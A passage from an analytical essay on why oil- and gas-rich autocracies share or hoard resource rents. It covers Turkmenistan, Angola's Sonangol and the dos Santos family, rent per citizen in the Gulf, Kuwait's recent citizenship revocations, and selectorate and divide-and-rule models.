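Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, who had been Niyazov's health minister, took over after his death. He reversed some of the damage within a year or so by restoring the pensions and lengthening schooling again. Global Witness reported that he also announced a commission to audit and close a fund named after Niyazov. But he did not make the country's accounts public. Three years later, Global Witness' *All That Gas?* (2009) described Turkmenistan as still a police state and perceived as more corrupt than before.

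The system for receiving gas money also survived, even though China replaced Ukraine as the main customer. Most gas revenue still went into a state account at Deutsche Bank when *Turkmenistan A Model Kleptocracy* (2021) appeared. Information from international lenders suggested that the government held about $35 billion in foreign currency in 2015. The country then had a severe economic crisis, with long queues for subsidized food, and nobody outside the government knew how much of the money was left.

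Berdimuhamedow's son Serdar became president in 2022, while the father remained powerful as head of the People's Council. In 2023 they opened Arkadag, a new city named after the father's official title. Its first phase reportedly cost $3.3 billion. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project has linked state food-import contracts to a nephew of the elder Berdimuhamedow. The regime now looks more like Equatorial Guinea's than it did under Niyazov, but there is much less evidence about the family's wealth, because no foreign court has examined it as French judges examined Teodorin's.

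Turkmenistan's official statistics add little reliable information. The official exchange rate alone can make a poor country look fairly well off. In 2006 that rate was 5,200 manats to the dollar, but almost everyone traded at about 25,000. The average state salary was therefore worth $2,400 a year at the official rate and about $500 at the street rate. The official rate also made total planned government spending of $3.3 billion look like $15.6 billion. A wide gap between the two rates still exists.

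Other figures are hard to believe. The government reported economic growth of 21 percent for 2005, though a year earlier Niyazov had admitted on television that many public employees had gone at least six months without pay. Turkmenistan never reported a case of coronavirus during the pandemic. The World Bank has stopped publishing economic estimates for the country because it considers the data unreliable.

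For these reasons, nobody can say what share of Turkmenistan's gas rent reaches its citizens. But the evidence indicates that the president controls most of the money, does not have to account for it, and has paid for expensive monuments while services were poor. Any study that uses official income figures to rank Turkmenistan precisely against other oil and gas states deserves suspicion.

### Angola's second treasury

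In Angola, the money passed through Sonangol, the state oil company, which had thousands of employees and a good reputation among foreign banks. Sonangol sold the state's share of the crude, chose which foreign companies could drill and collected much of what they owed the government. José Eduardo dos Santos, president from 1979 to 2017, appointed its managers. His party, the MPLA, has governed since independence in 1975.

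Sonangol was supposed to pass the government's oil revenue on to the treasury, but it first spent some of the money on the government's behalf, for example on fuel subsidies, housing projects and repayments of oil-backed loans. Economists call this quasi-fiscal spending because a company is doing what a government budget normally does. The finance ministry often received the details late or not at all. Parliament could not debate spending that did not appear in the budget, and Sonangol's managers could choose contractors with little outside scrutiny.

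In 2011 the IMF, which was lending to Angola and had access to the government's accounts, found that about $32 billion was unexplained for 2007 to 2010, equal to a quarter of the country's GDP. It compared the government's recorded surpluses with the changes in its savings and debt. For example, if a government records $50 billion in revenue and $40 billion in spending, its savings should rise or its debt fall by a total of $10 billion. If its finances improve by only $2 billion, $8 billion is unexplained.

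By 2012 the government and the IMF had revised this total to $31.4 billion and identified $27.2 billion of it, mainly as spending by Sonangol that the budget had left out. The other $4.2 billion remained unexplained. Newspapers had already called the money missing or stolen.

Neither the $32 billion nor the $4.2 billion measures how much people stole. Much of the $32 billion paid for real subsidies, buildings and debts. But a payment recorded in Sonangol's books shows only where the money went, not that the price was fair or the contractor was independent. As with Kuwait's land purchases, the accounts would record an inflated price in full.

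### Who got rich from Sonangol

Angola's system also enriched people outside the president's family. In 2012 the *Financial Times* reported that Manuel Vicente, who had just stepped down as head of Sonangol, and two powerful generals had held hidden shares in Nazaki, a local partner of the American company Cobalt in offshore oil exploration. Sonangol was responsible for awarding the exploration rights while Vicente ran it. Vicente and one of the generals confirmed that they had held shares but said they had done nothing illegal. Vicente later became Angola's vice president.

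The best-known beneficiary was the president's eldest daughter, Isabel dos Santos, whom *Forbes* named Africa's first female billionaire in 2013. She owned a quarter of Unitel, Angola's largest mobile phone company, and large stakes in banks and in Portuguese businesses. Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2020 as the *Luanda Leaks* showed that the state had often helped her build her fortune. She says that she built it herself.

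In 2006 Sonangol sold 40 percent of a business that indirectly owned part of Galp, a Portuguese oil company, to a company linked to her husband. The buyer paid 15 percent of the price up front, and Sonangol lent it the rest at low interest. The shares later rose in value to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the buyer stood to make a large profit on an investment that the state had mostly paid for. In 2021 arbitrators in the Netherlands declared the sale void and returned the stake to Sonangol.

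Unlike the cash and secret transfers at Riggs, this method involved a signed government contract and the sale of a real company. The buyer profited from terms that no ordinary buyer would have been offered, so investigators had to prove that the price or the loan was improper, which took years.

In 2016 dos Santos put his daughter in charge of Sonangol. His son José Filomeno was already running the country's $5 billion sovereign wealth fund. The family then controlled Angola's main source of income and a large part of its savings, much as the Obiangs did in Equatorial Guinea.

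### What changed after 2017

Dos Santos stepped down in 2017 and chose João Lourenço, a former defense minister from the same party, to succeed him. Within two months Lourenço dismissed Isabel dos Santos from Sonangol. The leaked documents showed that Sonangol paid about $38 million to a consulting firm in Dubai within hours of her dismissal. She says the payment was for work consultants had already done.

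Angolan courts froze her assets in the country at the end of 2019, and in 2023 a London judge froze up to £580 million more in a case that Unitel brought. Angolan prosecutors charged her with embezzlement and other crimes in January 2024. She lives abroad, denies the charges and calls them political. Her brother received a five-year sentence in 2020 over a transfer of $500 million from the central bank to an account in London. Angola's Constitutional Court later found that the trial had violated his rights, and Lourenço pardoned him in December 2024.

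Lourenço said in 2020 that his predecessor's circle had taken at least $24 billion from the state, more than half of it through Sonangol contracts. He had political reasons to name a large number, and no court has tested the total. He was a senior figure in the party throughout the period he described.

In 2019 his government moved the power to license oil companies from Sonangol to a new agency, so Sonangol no longer chose its own partners and competitors. The IMF agreed in 2018 to lend Angola $3.7 billion, which it later raised to about $4.5 billion, and required better reporting by state companies. These reforms make it harder to hide spending on the scale of 2007 to 2010. But the president still appoints the heads of both Sonangol and the agency, and critics in Angola complain that prosecutors have concentrated on the dos Santos family and its allies while leaving other rich party figures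 alone.

Most Angolans have gained little so far. Recent budgets have given roughly 6 to 8 percent of spending to education and 5 to 7 percent to health, while interest and repayments on debt from the previous two decades have often taken around half. A World Bank estimate based on a 2018–19 survey put about a third of Angolans below $2.15 a day, and UN figures suggest that fewer than six in ten have at least a basic supply of drinking water. Debt and falling oil output now limit what the government can spend. Its current budgets are therefore weaker evidence of predation than those of the boom years, when it had the money and spent much of it out of public view.

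## Population size and rent per citizen

The simplest of the four explanations is that generous rulers have fewer people to share the oil money with. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens and Angola has more than 30 million, so the same amount of oil provides far more money per citizen in Kuwait.

### The price of quiet

Suppose a ruler must spend T dollars a year on each citizen to stop people from turning against him, and rent per citizen is r. With N citizens, he spends N × T out of a total rent of N × r. The N cancels out, so the share of the rent he gives up is T/r.

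The table shows three invented countries that each earn $30 billion a year in rent. Quiet costs $5,000 per citizen in all of them.

| Citizens | Rent per citizen (r) | Cost of quiet | Share given up (T/r) | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $30,000 | $5 billion | 17% | $25 billion |
| 5 million | $6,000 | $25 billion | 83% | $5 billion |
| 30 million | $1,000 | $150 billion | 500% | Impossible |

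Suppose a ruler receives $30 billion in resource rent and must pay each citizen $5,000 to prevent unrest. With one million citizens, the payments cost a sixth of the rent, and he would be foolish to risk his position to save that money. With five million, they cost five-sixths of the rent, and he may decide that police are cheaper. With 30 million, he cannot prevent unrest this way, because even handing over all the rent would leave him $4,000 short for each citizen.

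This argument assumes that T stays about the same as r rises. If people in richer oil states want proportionately more, T/r is the same everywhere and the number of citizens explains nothing. Kuwait's budget suggests that T does rise. If half of the state's spending on wages, energy and housing is a real transfer, each citizen gets about $22,000 a year out of an oil rent of about $45,000 per citizen. A transfer of $5,000 each would take only 11 percent of that rent.

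### Rent per citizen in the five countries

*Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* (Cammett, Diwan and Leber 2019) gives oil and gas rents per resident in the Middle East for 2014. Multiplying these by the number of residents per citizen, about nine in Qatar and three in Kuwait, gives a rough rent per citizen. The table leaves out the other three countries, so the figures for those countries come from other years and are less comparable.

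| Country | Residents | Citizens | Rent per head | Rent per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 3.2 million | About 350,000 | $35,492 (2014) | Roughly $300,000 |
| Kuwait | 5.1 million | About 1.5 million | $27,854 (2014) | Roughly $90,000 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1.2 million | No reliable figure | About $11,000 (2012) | Only rent per head available |
| Angola | 22 million | Most residents | About $1,900 (2009, oil exports) | Only rent per head available |
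| Turkmenistan | 5 million | Most residents | About $400 (2006, gas sales) | Only rent per head available |

The populations for Qatar and Kuwait are recent, and the others are from the same year as the rent figure. *OPEC Oil Export Revenues, 2009* (2010) puts Angola's oil export earnings in 2009 at $42.2 billion, or $3,294 per head, but the per-head figure implies only 12.8 million Angolans, which is far too few. Oil was much cheaper in 2009 than in 2014, so Angola's rent per head would have been somewhat higher in 2014. The figure for Turkmenistan is the least reliable, because it leaves out oil and predates the pipeline to China.

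Even large errors would not change the order much. A Kuwaiti's share of the rent was dozens of times an Angolan's.

The amounts have fallen since then. Qatar's government expected oil and gas revenue of about $120,000 per citizen in 2025, and Kuwait's government collected about $41,000 per citizen in the year to March 2025. These government revenues exclude profits that the state companies kept. Angola pumped roughly 1.1 million barrels a day in 2024, worth less than $900 per person before costs.

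### Extreme and middling rentiers

In *The Wages of Oil* (2015), the political scientist Michael Herb divides the Gulf monarchies by rent per citizen. He calls Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) "extreme" rentiers, and Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain "middling" rentiers, which also live largely on oil but have less of it per citizen.

Dividing rent by all residents rather than by citizens would put some of these countries in the wrong group. In 2014 rent per resident was $12,416 in Saudi Arabia and $11,698 in the UAE, but only about a tenth of the UAE's residents are citizens, so its rent per citizen was several times Saudi Arabia's.

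Unlike other resource-rich states, the extreme rentiers can afford to give a government job to almost any citizen who wants one. In Kuwait, the number of people the state hires depends on how many citizens graduate, whether or not ministries need them. From 1999 to 2006, about 98,000 eligible Kuwaitis applied through the central hiring system and 78,000 got jobs. In the years with detailed records, nearly all of those who were not hired were women with no more than a high school education.

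The average Kuwaiti government employee earned about $36,000 a year in 2007–08, according to a World Bank report that Herb cites. If one citizen in four held such a job, the wage bill would be $9,000 per citizen. Kuwait's 2014 rent would cover that bill ten times over, but the bill is nearly five times Angola's oil export income per head in 2009.

Sharing is even easier for Qatar's ruler to afford. The country had only 159,000 citizens of working age in 2011, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Paying each of them $100,000 would have cost about $16 billion, less than the $24 billion Qatar earned from oil exports alone in 2009.

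A country can also slip from one group toward the other as its population grows. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, finds that tighter budgets and growing numbers of citizens are shutting young people in the Gulf monarchies out of government jobs. Older citizens keep their jobs, so the rulers still share the rent, but with a smaller part of the population.

### How transfers affect the will and ability to rebel

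Cammett and colleagues set out to explain why some oil-rich autocrats let private business grow while others suppress it. Their model also gives the size of the transfer a ruler needs to make to prevent a revolt. This transfer depends on what people could win or lose by revolting. The model states it for a whole country, and dividing by the number of citizens makes it easier to follow.

Each citizen earns y from private work and receives T from the government. If people revolt, they win with probability p and take the whole rent, r. Whoever wins, the fighting destroys a fraction c of private income.

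- Staying quiet is worth T + y.
- Revolting is worth p × r + (1 − c) × y on average.

People stay quiet if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The smallest transfer that prevents a revolt is therefore:

T = p × r − c × y

If rent is $30,000 per citizen, private income is $8,000, a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, and fighting would destroy half of private income, then T is $9,000 − $4,000 = $5,000.

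Transfers reduce the will to rebel because people who revolt lose them. Private income also reduces it, because people with shops and houses have more to lose. The basic model represents the ability to rebel with p and assumes that transfers do not affect it, though in practice they might. Cammett and colleagues note that a ruler who hands out jobs and favors through patrons can watch the recipients more closely, which lowers the chance of a successful revolt.

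The model reverses part of the simple calculation. If rent doubles to $60,000 and nothing else changes, T rises to $14,000, and the share the ruler gives up rises from 17 to 23 percent. Larger rents make sharing affordable, but they also increase the gain from seizing the government. The model fits Kuwait's spending better than a fixed price does.

The two also give different results for poor countries. With rent of $1,000 and private income of $2,000, a revolt would win $300 on average and destroy $1,000. Nobody gains by rebelling, so the ruler doesn't need to pay anything. Under the fixed price of $5,000, the same ruler could never have paid enough.

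### Why middle-rent states repress most

Private wealth can affect the chance of a successful revolt. Richer citizens can pay for organizers and weapons, so p rises with y. A ruler who protects property and enforces contracts therefore gives people more to lose from a revolt but also makes a revolt more likely to succeed. Which effect matters more depends on the rent, as these invented numbers show. In every row, fighting destroys half of private income.

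| Situation | Rent per citizen | Private income | Chance a revolt succeeds | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle rent, business restricted | $6,000 | $2,000 | 30% | $800 |
| Middle rent, business free | $6,000 | $3,000 | 45% | $1,200 |
| High rent, business restricted | $30,000 | $8,000 | 90% | $23,000 |
| High rent, business free | $30,000 | $12,000 | 91% | $21,300 |

In the middle-rent country, freeing business raises what the ruler has to pay by half, so he holds business back. In the high-rent country, people are already rich enough to win a revolt. More private wealth can hardly improve their chances but gives them more to lose, so the ruler saves money by letting business grow. When rents are very low, no revolt is worthwhile, and the ruler can let business grow to tax it.

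Cammett and colleagues expect the middle-rent ruler to repress people as well as firms, because he has enough oil money to be worth overthrowing but too little to satisfy everyone. They tested this with a 0-to-8 index of how far governments respect people's physical safety, for example by not torturing or killing opponents. Among autocracies in 2010–2014, the middle-rent states tended to score worst, while those with very high or very low rents did better. Algeria was less violent than this pattern suggests, and Libya and Saudi Arabia were more violent.

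Repressive rulers can still share, though. In Algeria, a middle-rent state, subsidies were worth 27 percent of GDP in 2016, while all labor income came to only 15 percent. Cammett and colleagues interpret this as a bargain with the poor at the expense of the middle class. The poor get cheap food and fuel, and the ruler keeps independent businesses from becoming rich enough to fund an opposition.

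The evidence for the model is fairly weak. The paper acknowledges that its equations illustrate the argument but do not prove it in general. The assumption that rich citizens would almost certainly win a revolt is doubtful, because rulers with more oil money can also buy better police and attract foreign protectors. Most of the high-rent cases are Gulf monarchies, so their milder treatment of citizens could come from something else they share. Cammett and colleagues reply that Jordan and Morocco, monarchies without oil, have weaker rule of law than the Gulf states. That makes monarchy alone an unlikely explanation but does not rule out the Gulf's particular history.

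High rent per citizen may also be partly a result of sharing. Developing an oilfield takes years of investment, which few companies will risk in a country that might collapse. Iraq has enormous reserves but has struggled to produce as much as they would allow. If Gulf rulers could pump more because merchants and tribes already trusted them to share the proceeds, then that trust preceded the high rents.

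### Oil that rebels cannot reach

Equatorial Guinea is the hardest case for the model. Cammett and colleagues' logic implies that its rent of about $11,000 per head should have made President Obiang share the money or lose power, but he has done neither. In 2012, 77 percent of the population was poor and 69 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five.

Their explanation is that a revolt there is very unlikely to succeed. Most of the oil lies under deep water and the capital, Malabo, was on an island, so the army could easily defend both. If the chance of success is 5 percent, private income is $1,000 and fighting would destroy half of it, the transfer needed is $550 − $500 = $50 per person, less than half a percent of the rent.

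This may well be part of the answer, but offshore oil cannot be enough by itself, because most of Qatar's gas and much of Brunei's oil also lie offshore, and both countries share widely. Equatorial Guinea's island capital is more distinctive. But Cammett and colleagues added this special case because Equatorial Guinea did not fit, so the country cannot count as evidence for it. Better evidence would come from other countries where rebels could not reach the oil or the government.

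### How well rent per citizen predicts sharing

Qatar fits the explanation well today. Matching Kuwait's spending per citizen would have cost its ruler about 7 percent of the 2014 rent. But Qatar had even fewer citizens in the 1950s, when the ruling family kept a large part of the oil income, so a small population did not make those early rulers share.

Angola also fits, but only partly. Equal shares of its 2009 oil exports would have given each person about $1,900, too little to fund Kuwaiti salaries and housing loans. But the money could easily have paid for clinics, since spending $100 a person on health care would have taken about 5 percent of it. Low rent per citizen explains why Angolans do not live like Kuwaitis, but not why so many lacked safe water during the boom.

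Brunei, a sultanate on the island of Borneo with fewer than half a million people, also fits this explanation well. Its citizens get free schooling and health care and pay no income tax. In 2000 its government accused the sultan's brother, a former finance minister, of taking about $15 billion. With so few citizens, a ruling family can live in extraordinary luxury and still look after everyone else. But Brunei does little to show which explanation is right, because it is also a hereditary monarchy with a long history of British protection, much like the small Gulf states.

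Gabon, in Central Africa, is a weaker test. It had about 1.5 million people during the oil boom of the early 2010s, and Cammett and colleagues count it as a middle-rent autocracy with weak rule of law. The Bongo family ruled from 1967 until a coup in 2023. The state hired many civil servants, but about a third of the population was still poor in 2017. One might expect this partial sharing from a ruler near the middle row of the first table, where keeping citizens quiet is affordable but expensive, but almost any other outcome would fit that row too.

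Libya earned $5,421 per head from oil exports in 2009 and Saudi Arabia earned $5,368, according to *OPEC Oil Export Revenues, 2009*. Saudi citizens had somewhat larger shares than these figures suggest, because more of the country's residents were foreigners. Both governments provided free schooling and health care and hired large numbers of citizens, so similar rents went with broadly similar benefits. But the two rulers treated business very differently. Saudi Arabia developed internationally competitive firms, while Libya had such weak rule of law that Cammett and colleagues treat it as an outlier. A revolt overthrew Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

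Libya also shows how much the choice of year matters. Its rent per head in 2014 was only $2,952, because fighting had shut down much of its oil production, so that figure greatly understates how much Gaddafi had to share.

Equatorial Guinea is the clearest failure. Cammett and colleagues compare its rent per head with the UAE's, but this exaggerates the similarity because foreigners make up about nine-tenths of the UAE's residents. The UAE's rent per citizen was around $100,000. Equatorial Guinea's would have been only about $16,500, even if a third of its residents were foreigners.

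Rent of $11,000 a head was still enough to share widely. For 1.2 million people, it came to $13.2 billion a year. Spending an extra $500 on every resident would have cost $600 million, less than 5 percent of the total, and would have made a big difference in a country where half the population lacked clean water. Oman had a similar rent per head and shared it widely.

### Means without a motive

Rent per citizen limits what a ruler can give. No Angolan president could have offered every family a Kuwaiti standard of living, and growing populations are making it harder for Gulf rulers to keep providing one. This limit also explains why nearly all of the most generous oil states have small populations.

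But a ruler who can share cheaply can also keep everything, and he is richer if he does. In the T/r calculation, his motive for sharing comes from T, the amount people must receive before they stay quiet. If they would stay quiet for nothing, T is zero and a selfish ruler gives nothing, however large r is. Determining T requires knowing not just the number of citizens but also who could threaten the ruler and what they want.

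Herb (2017) argues in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that rents work through many channels and that their effects depend on other conditions. Norway, for example, already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it has stayed democratic.

### Choosing who counts as a citizen

Rulers partly decide how many citizens their country has. If Qatar had given citizenship to everyone living there, its rent per citizen in 2014 would have been about $35,000 instead of roughly $300,000. A 2005 law requires foreigners to live in Qatar for 25 years before they can apply, and few ever become citizens. Cammett and colleagues note that decisions about who became a citizen helped keep the number of people sharing Gulf oil wealth small.

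Kuwait's 1959 nationality law reserved citizenship "by origin" for people who had settled there before 1920 and stayed. Others could become citizens only by naturalization, which gave them fewer political rights. Townspeople could often prove residence with land deeds and birth certificates, but Bedouin families, who moved with their herds, usually had no such papers. Some residents never received any nationality, and they and their descendants are known as Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without".

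Kuwaiti rulers have also added citizens when it suited them. Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, a member of the ruling family, wanted to become crown prince, a post that requires parliament's approval, so he registered many Bedouins as citizens by origin to gain loyal voters. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites Jill Crystal's finding that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. Each new citizen also gained a claim on the oil money, so Jaber al-Ali was winning votes partly at the state's expense.

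### Kuwait's revocations since 2024

Kuwait's government began removing citizenship on a large scale in March 2024, a few months after Emir Meshal al-Ahmad took power. By April 15, 2026, the Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases, equal to 4.6 percent of the official citizen population of 1.545 million. A Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total could be 250,000 to 300,000 once it includes wives, children and grandchildren who held citizenship through the people named.

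The government's own figure is lower and older. The interior minister put the number at close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped regularly announcing totals the next month (bne IntelliNews, *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, 2026). After the April count, the government revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), another 415 in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and 33 more in a decision published on December 6 (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

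Officials say they are correcting fraud, such as false claims of descent, and enforcing the ban on dual nationality. The interior minister has also spoken of past governments "purchasing loyalties" with citizenship, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Revokes 12,000 Citizenships in Three Months*. Some of this certainly happened, but New Lines Magazine found that most of the people affected had obtained citizenship legally. The largest group was foreign-born wives of Kuwaiti men, an estimated 31,703 of whom lost their citizenship in under two months. Others had received it for exceptional service to the country or were children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers.

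Losing citizenship can mean losing a public job and access to state services, according to *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) by ADHRB, a human rights group that covers the Gulf. ADHRB also says that a law that took effect in April 2026 sharply limited the courts' power to review nationality decisions. In July the government abolished naturalization, so it can now make large changes to the number of citizens only by removing people.

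bne IntelliNews interprets the campaign as a way to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits while the budget is under strain. The possible savings are substantial. At about $22,000 per citizen, removing 71,059 people from all benefits would save $1.6 billion a year, and removing 300,000 would save $6.6 billion. Kuwait's deficit in the year to March 2026 was about $23 billion.

Still, money does not explain the campaign well. It began two years before the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the state had an enormous investment fund to draw on. The emir has talked mainly about identity, promising in March 2025 to return Kuwait to its "native people". He had also suspended parliament, where Bedouins formed much of the opposition, and some former members see the revocations as part of an attack on Kuwaiti democracy. The interior minister also said that women who had lost citizenship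 acquired through marriage could get their privileges back if their "security file is clean", so the government has not simply tried to cut off everyone it removed.

That condition makes the benefits depend on good behavior. A young Kuwaiti whose family had broken no rules told New Lines Magazine that he could wake up one day and no longer be a citizen. Few people in Kuwait openly criticize the campaign. In the model's terms, the threat of revocation gives each person more to lose by opposing the ruler, so the emir may be able to keep people quiet without paying them more.

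## Whose support the ruler needs

The second explanation is that a ruler pays the people who could remove him, even if he could afford to pay every citizen. If those people are a few dozen relatives and generals, he can make them all rich for much less than a national health service would cost. Everyone else then benefits only from things that those few people also want.

### Coalitions and public goods

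Selectorate theory is the best-known version of this idea. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep.

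In a direct presidential election, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is half of them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a prime minister can win with half the voters in half the districts, or a quarter of the total. A dictator may need only a few officers and party officials.

Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he could instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. If he needs 100, the cash comes to only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good.

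Most leaders provide both public goods and private rewards. An example with invented numbers shows how the mix depends on W, the number of supporters the ruler needs. A ruler with a budget of 100 spends x on public goods and gives g to each supporter, so x + W × g = 100. Each supporter's benefit is √x + g. The square root means that a country's first few clinics help people more than later ones.

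When public spending is x, one more unit of it raises each supporter's benefit by 1/(2√x). The same unit in cash, split among W supporters, raises it by 1/W. The ruler gets the most for his supporters when these two amounts are equal, which happens when x = W²/4.

| Supporters needed (W) | Public spending (x) | Private payment to each supporter (g) | Supporter's benefit | Everyone else's benefit |
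|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The ruler with four supporters spends 4 percent of the budget on the public, and the ruler with twenty spends all of it. They are equally selfish, but private payments are a poor way to please twenty people.

If oil raised the budget to 1,000, the ruler with four supporters would still spend only 4 on the public but could raise the private payment to 249 each. This result is extreme because the formula is simple. In the general model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, people outside the coalition gain something when resources grow. But the illustration shows how oil money can keep private payments attractive in larger coalitions. Private payments stop once the ruler needs 20 supporters if the budget is 100, but continue until he needs 64 if it is 1,000.

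### Why supporters stay loyal

So far the ruler has spent the whole budget. Whether he can keep some of it for himself depends on what a challenger could offer his supporters.

A challenger can promise to spend everything this year, but he cannot credibly promise anything about later years. Once in power, he will learn which members of the selectorate he likes and can trust, and rebuild his coalition around them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that anyone who helped him win has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. The current ruler has already chosen his favorites, so his supporters can expect their payments to continue.

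If people value a payment next year at half of the same payment now, then payments in all future years are together worth as much as one payment today (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). When the ruler needs four supporters and the selectorate is 400, a supporter who defects gets 24 this year and then has a 1 percent chance of a lasting place.

- Staying is worth 12.06 now and 12.06 later, or 24.12.
- Defecting is worth 24 now and 1 percent of 12.06 later, or 24.12.

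The ruler can therefore keep his supporters by paying each of them about half what the challenger offers. If the selectorate has only eight members, a defector has a 50 percent chance of a lasting place, and the ruler must pay his supporters 16 each to keep them.

| W | S | Chance of a lasting place after defecting | Private payment each | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 16 | 32 |
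| 4 | 400 | 1% | 12.06 | 48 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5% | 3.80 | 37 |
| 20 | 400 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate suits the ruler best, because his supporters have a lot to lose and he can easily replace them. In the last row, nobody receives private payments, so supporters lose nothing by switching sides and the ruler has to spend the whole budget to match his rival.

The ruler can pay patient supporters even less, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that in politics of this kind "patience is not a virtue". If supporters valued next year's payment at 90 percent of this year's, the ruler with four supporters and a selectorate of 400 could pay them about 2.4 each and keep 86. They would accept so little because a long series of small payments would be worth more to them than one large payment from a challenger.

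### Divide and rule

Selectorate theory explains how a ruler keeps his supporters, but many plunderers seem to have hardly any. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2003), Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier ask how a ruler can tax nearly everyone heavily for decades without the victims uniting to remove him.

Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, which might be two regions or two ethnic groups. The ruler taxes both groups and also receives resource rents and foreign aid. He falls only if both groups turn against him, and each round of the game goes as follows:

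1. The ruler announces taxes and payments for each group.
2. Either group may propose removing him.
3. If one does, he makes a new offer before the other group answers.
4. If the second group agrees to remove him, the country becomes a democracy for good, with no taxes and with the rents split equally. If it refuses, he stays and carries out his new offer.

The ruler's best reply to a proposal is to tax the group that made it as heavily as he can and offer everything he has to the other group as a bribe. He only has to do this for one round, and can then go back to taxing both. If the bribe would be large enough, the first group knows that its proposal would fail, so it never makes one. The ruler never has to pay the bribe, and both groups stay poor.

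The calculation is easiest for a country whose only income is a rent of 100 per round. Democracy would give each group 50 in every round, while the ruler can offer one group a single bribe of 100. If people value the next round at 40 percent of this one, democracy is worth 50/(1 − 0.4), or about 83, to each group. A group would take the bribe, so the ruler can keep the whole rent. If people value the next round at 60 percent, democracy is worth 125 and the bribe alone is too small. To stay in power, the ruler has to pay each group about 17 in every round and keeps two-thirds of the rent.

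Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. In one, patient people in a ruler's coalition accept less because they want the favors to continue, while in the other, patient people outside the coalition are harder to bribe because they care more about what they would gain from a better government.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that rents help the ruler only if the groups value the next round at less than half of this one. Rents let the ruler offer a bigger bribe, but they also give people more to share in a democracy. Foreign aid that would end with the ruler always helps him, because a democracy would not receive it.

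Low productivity usually helps the ruler as well, because less productive groups have less to gain from getting rid of his taxes. But if people are very impatient, low productivity hurts him, because taxing a productive group also gives him more money to bribe the other one. For rents and low productivity both to help the ruler, people must value the next round at between about 37 and 50 percent of this one, and the range is narrower in some versions of the model. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a round lasts longer than a year, which makes such impatience less strange, but nobody has measured it.

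Inequality between the two groups makes unlimited plunder harder. The richer group would gain more from democracy, so the ruler has to tax it less or pay it more. The abstract of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper states the opposite, but the proofs and conclusion support this result. They think it may be why powerful cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius limited what their governments could take. But the result depends on the order of moves. If both groups had already agreed to remove the ruler, he could choose which one to bribe. He would bribe the poorer one, so greater inequality could help him.

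The main historical example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997. In his first decade he sent 29 of 212 leading officials straight from their posts to prison and removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. Many later returned to favor. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, for example, was foreign minister when Mobutu's government accused him of treason and sentenced him to death in 1977. Two years later he was prime minister, by 1981 he was in exile, and by 1985 he was ambassador to the United States.

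Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, made members of congress sign resignation letters when they took office. Between 1942 and 1947, the 42-seat lower house had 139 resignations.

Mobutu and Trujillo fit the model only loosely. In the model, the threat of a bribe is enough and the ruler never has to punish anyone, but both men punished people constantly. They also moved individual politicians around rather than buying off whole groups of producers. Their constant dismissals illustrate selectorate theory's loyalty effect at least as well, since they reminded every official how easily the ruler could replace him.

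### Relatives, ministers and generals

The loyalty effect may help explain why President Obiang's relatives kept their posts and companies in Equatorial Guinea, while President Niyazov's officials in Turkmenistan could lose everything.

Obiang's coalition comes largely from his own clan, from the Mongomo district on the mainland. His most likely replacement has always been another relative, just as he replaced his uncle in 1979. Clan members would have a good chance of a place under the next ruler, so Obiang has to pay them well. His position resembles the table row where S is 8. Niyazov could choose ministers from thousands of former Soviet officials, none of whom had a family claim to power. His position was closer to the row where S is 400, in which supporters are cheap and the ruler keeps more.

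This is a guess about the sizes of the two selectorates, since nobody has counted either. Obiang may also just prefer to enrich his family. But the theory could explain why one small circle became rich and secure while the other lived in fear.

Angola's coalition was probably larger than either of these. José Eduardo dos Santos had to keep the support of senior figures in the ruling party and of the generals who won the civil war in 2002. His successor, João Lourenço, was from the same party, but he rebuilt the coalition, as selectorate theory predicts a new leader will. He soon removed the dos Santos children from their posts, although they had looked like permanent members.

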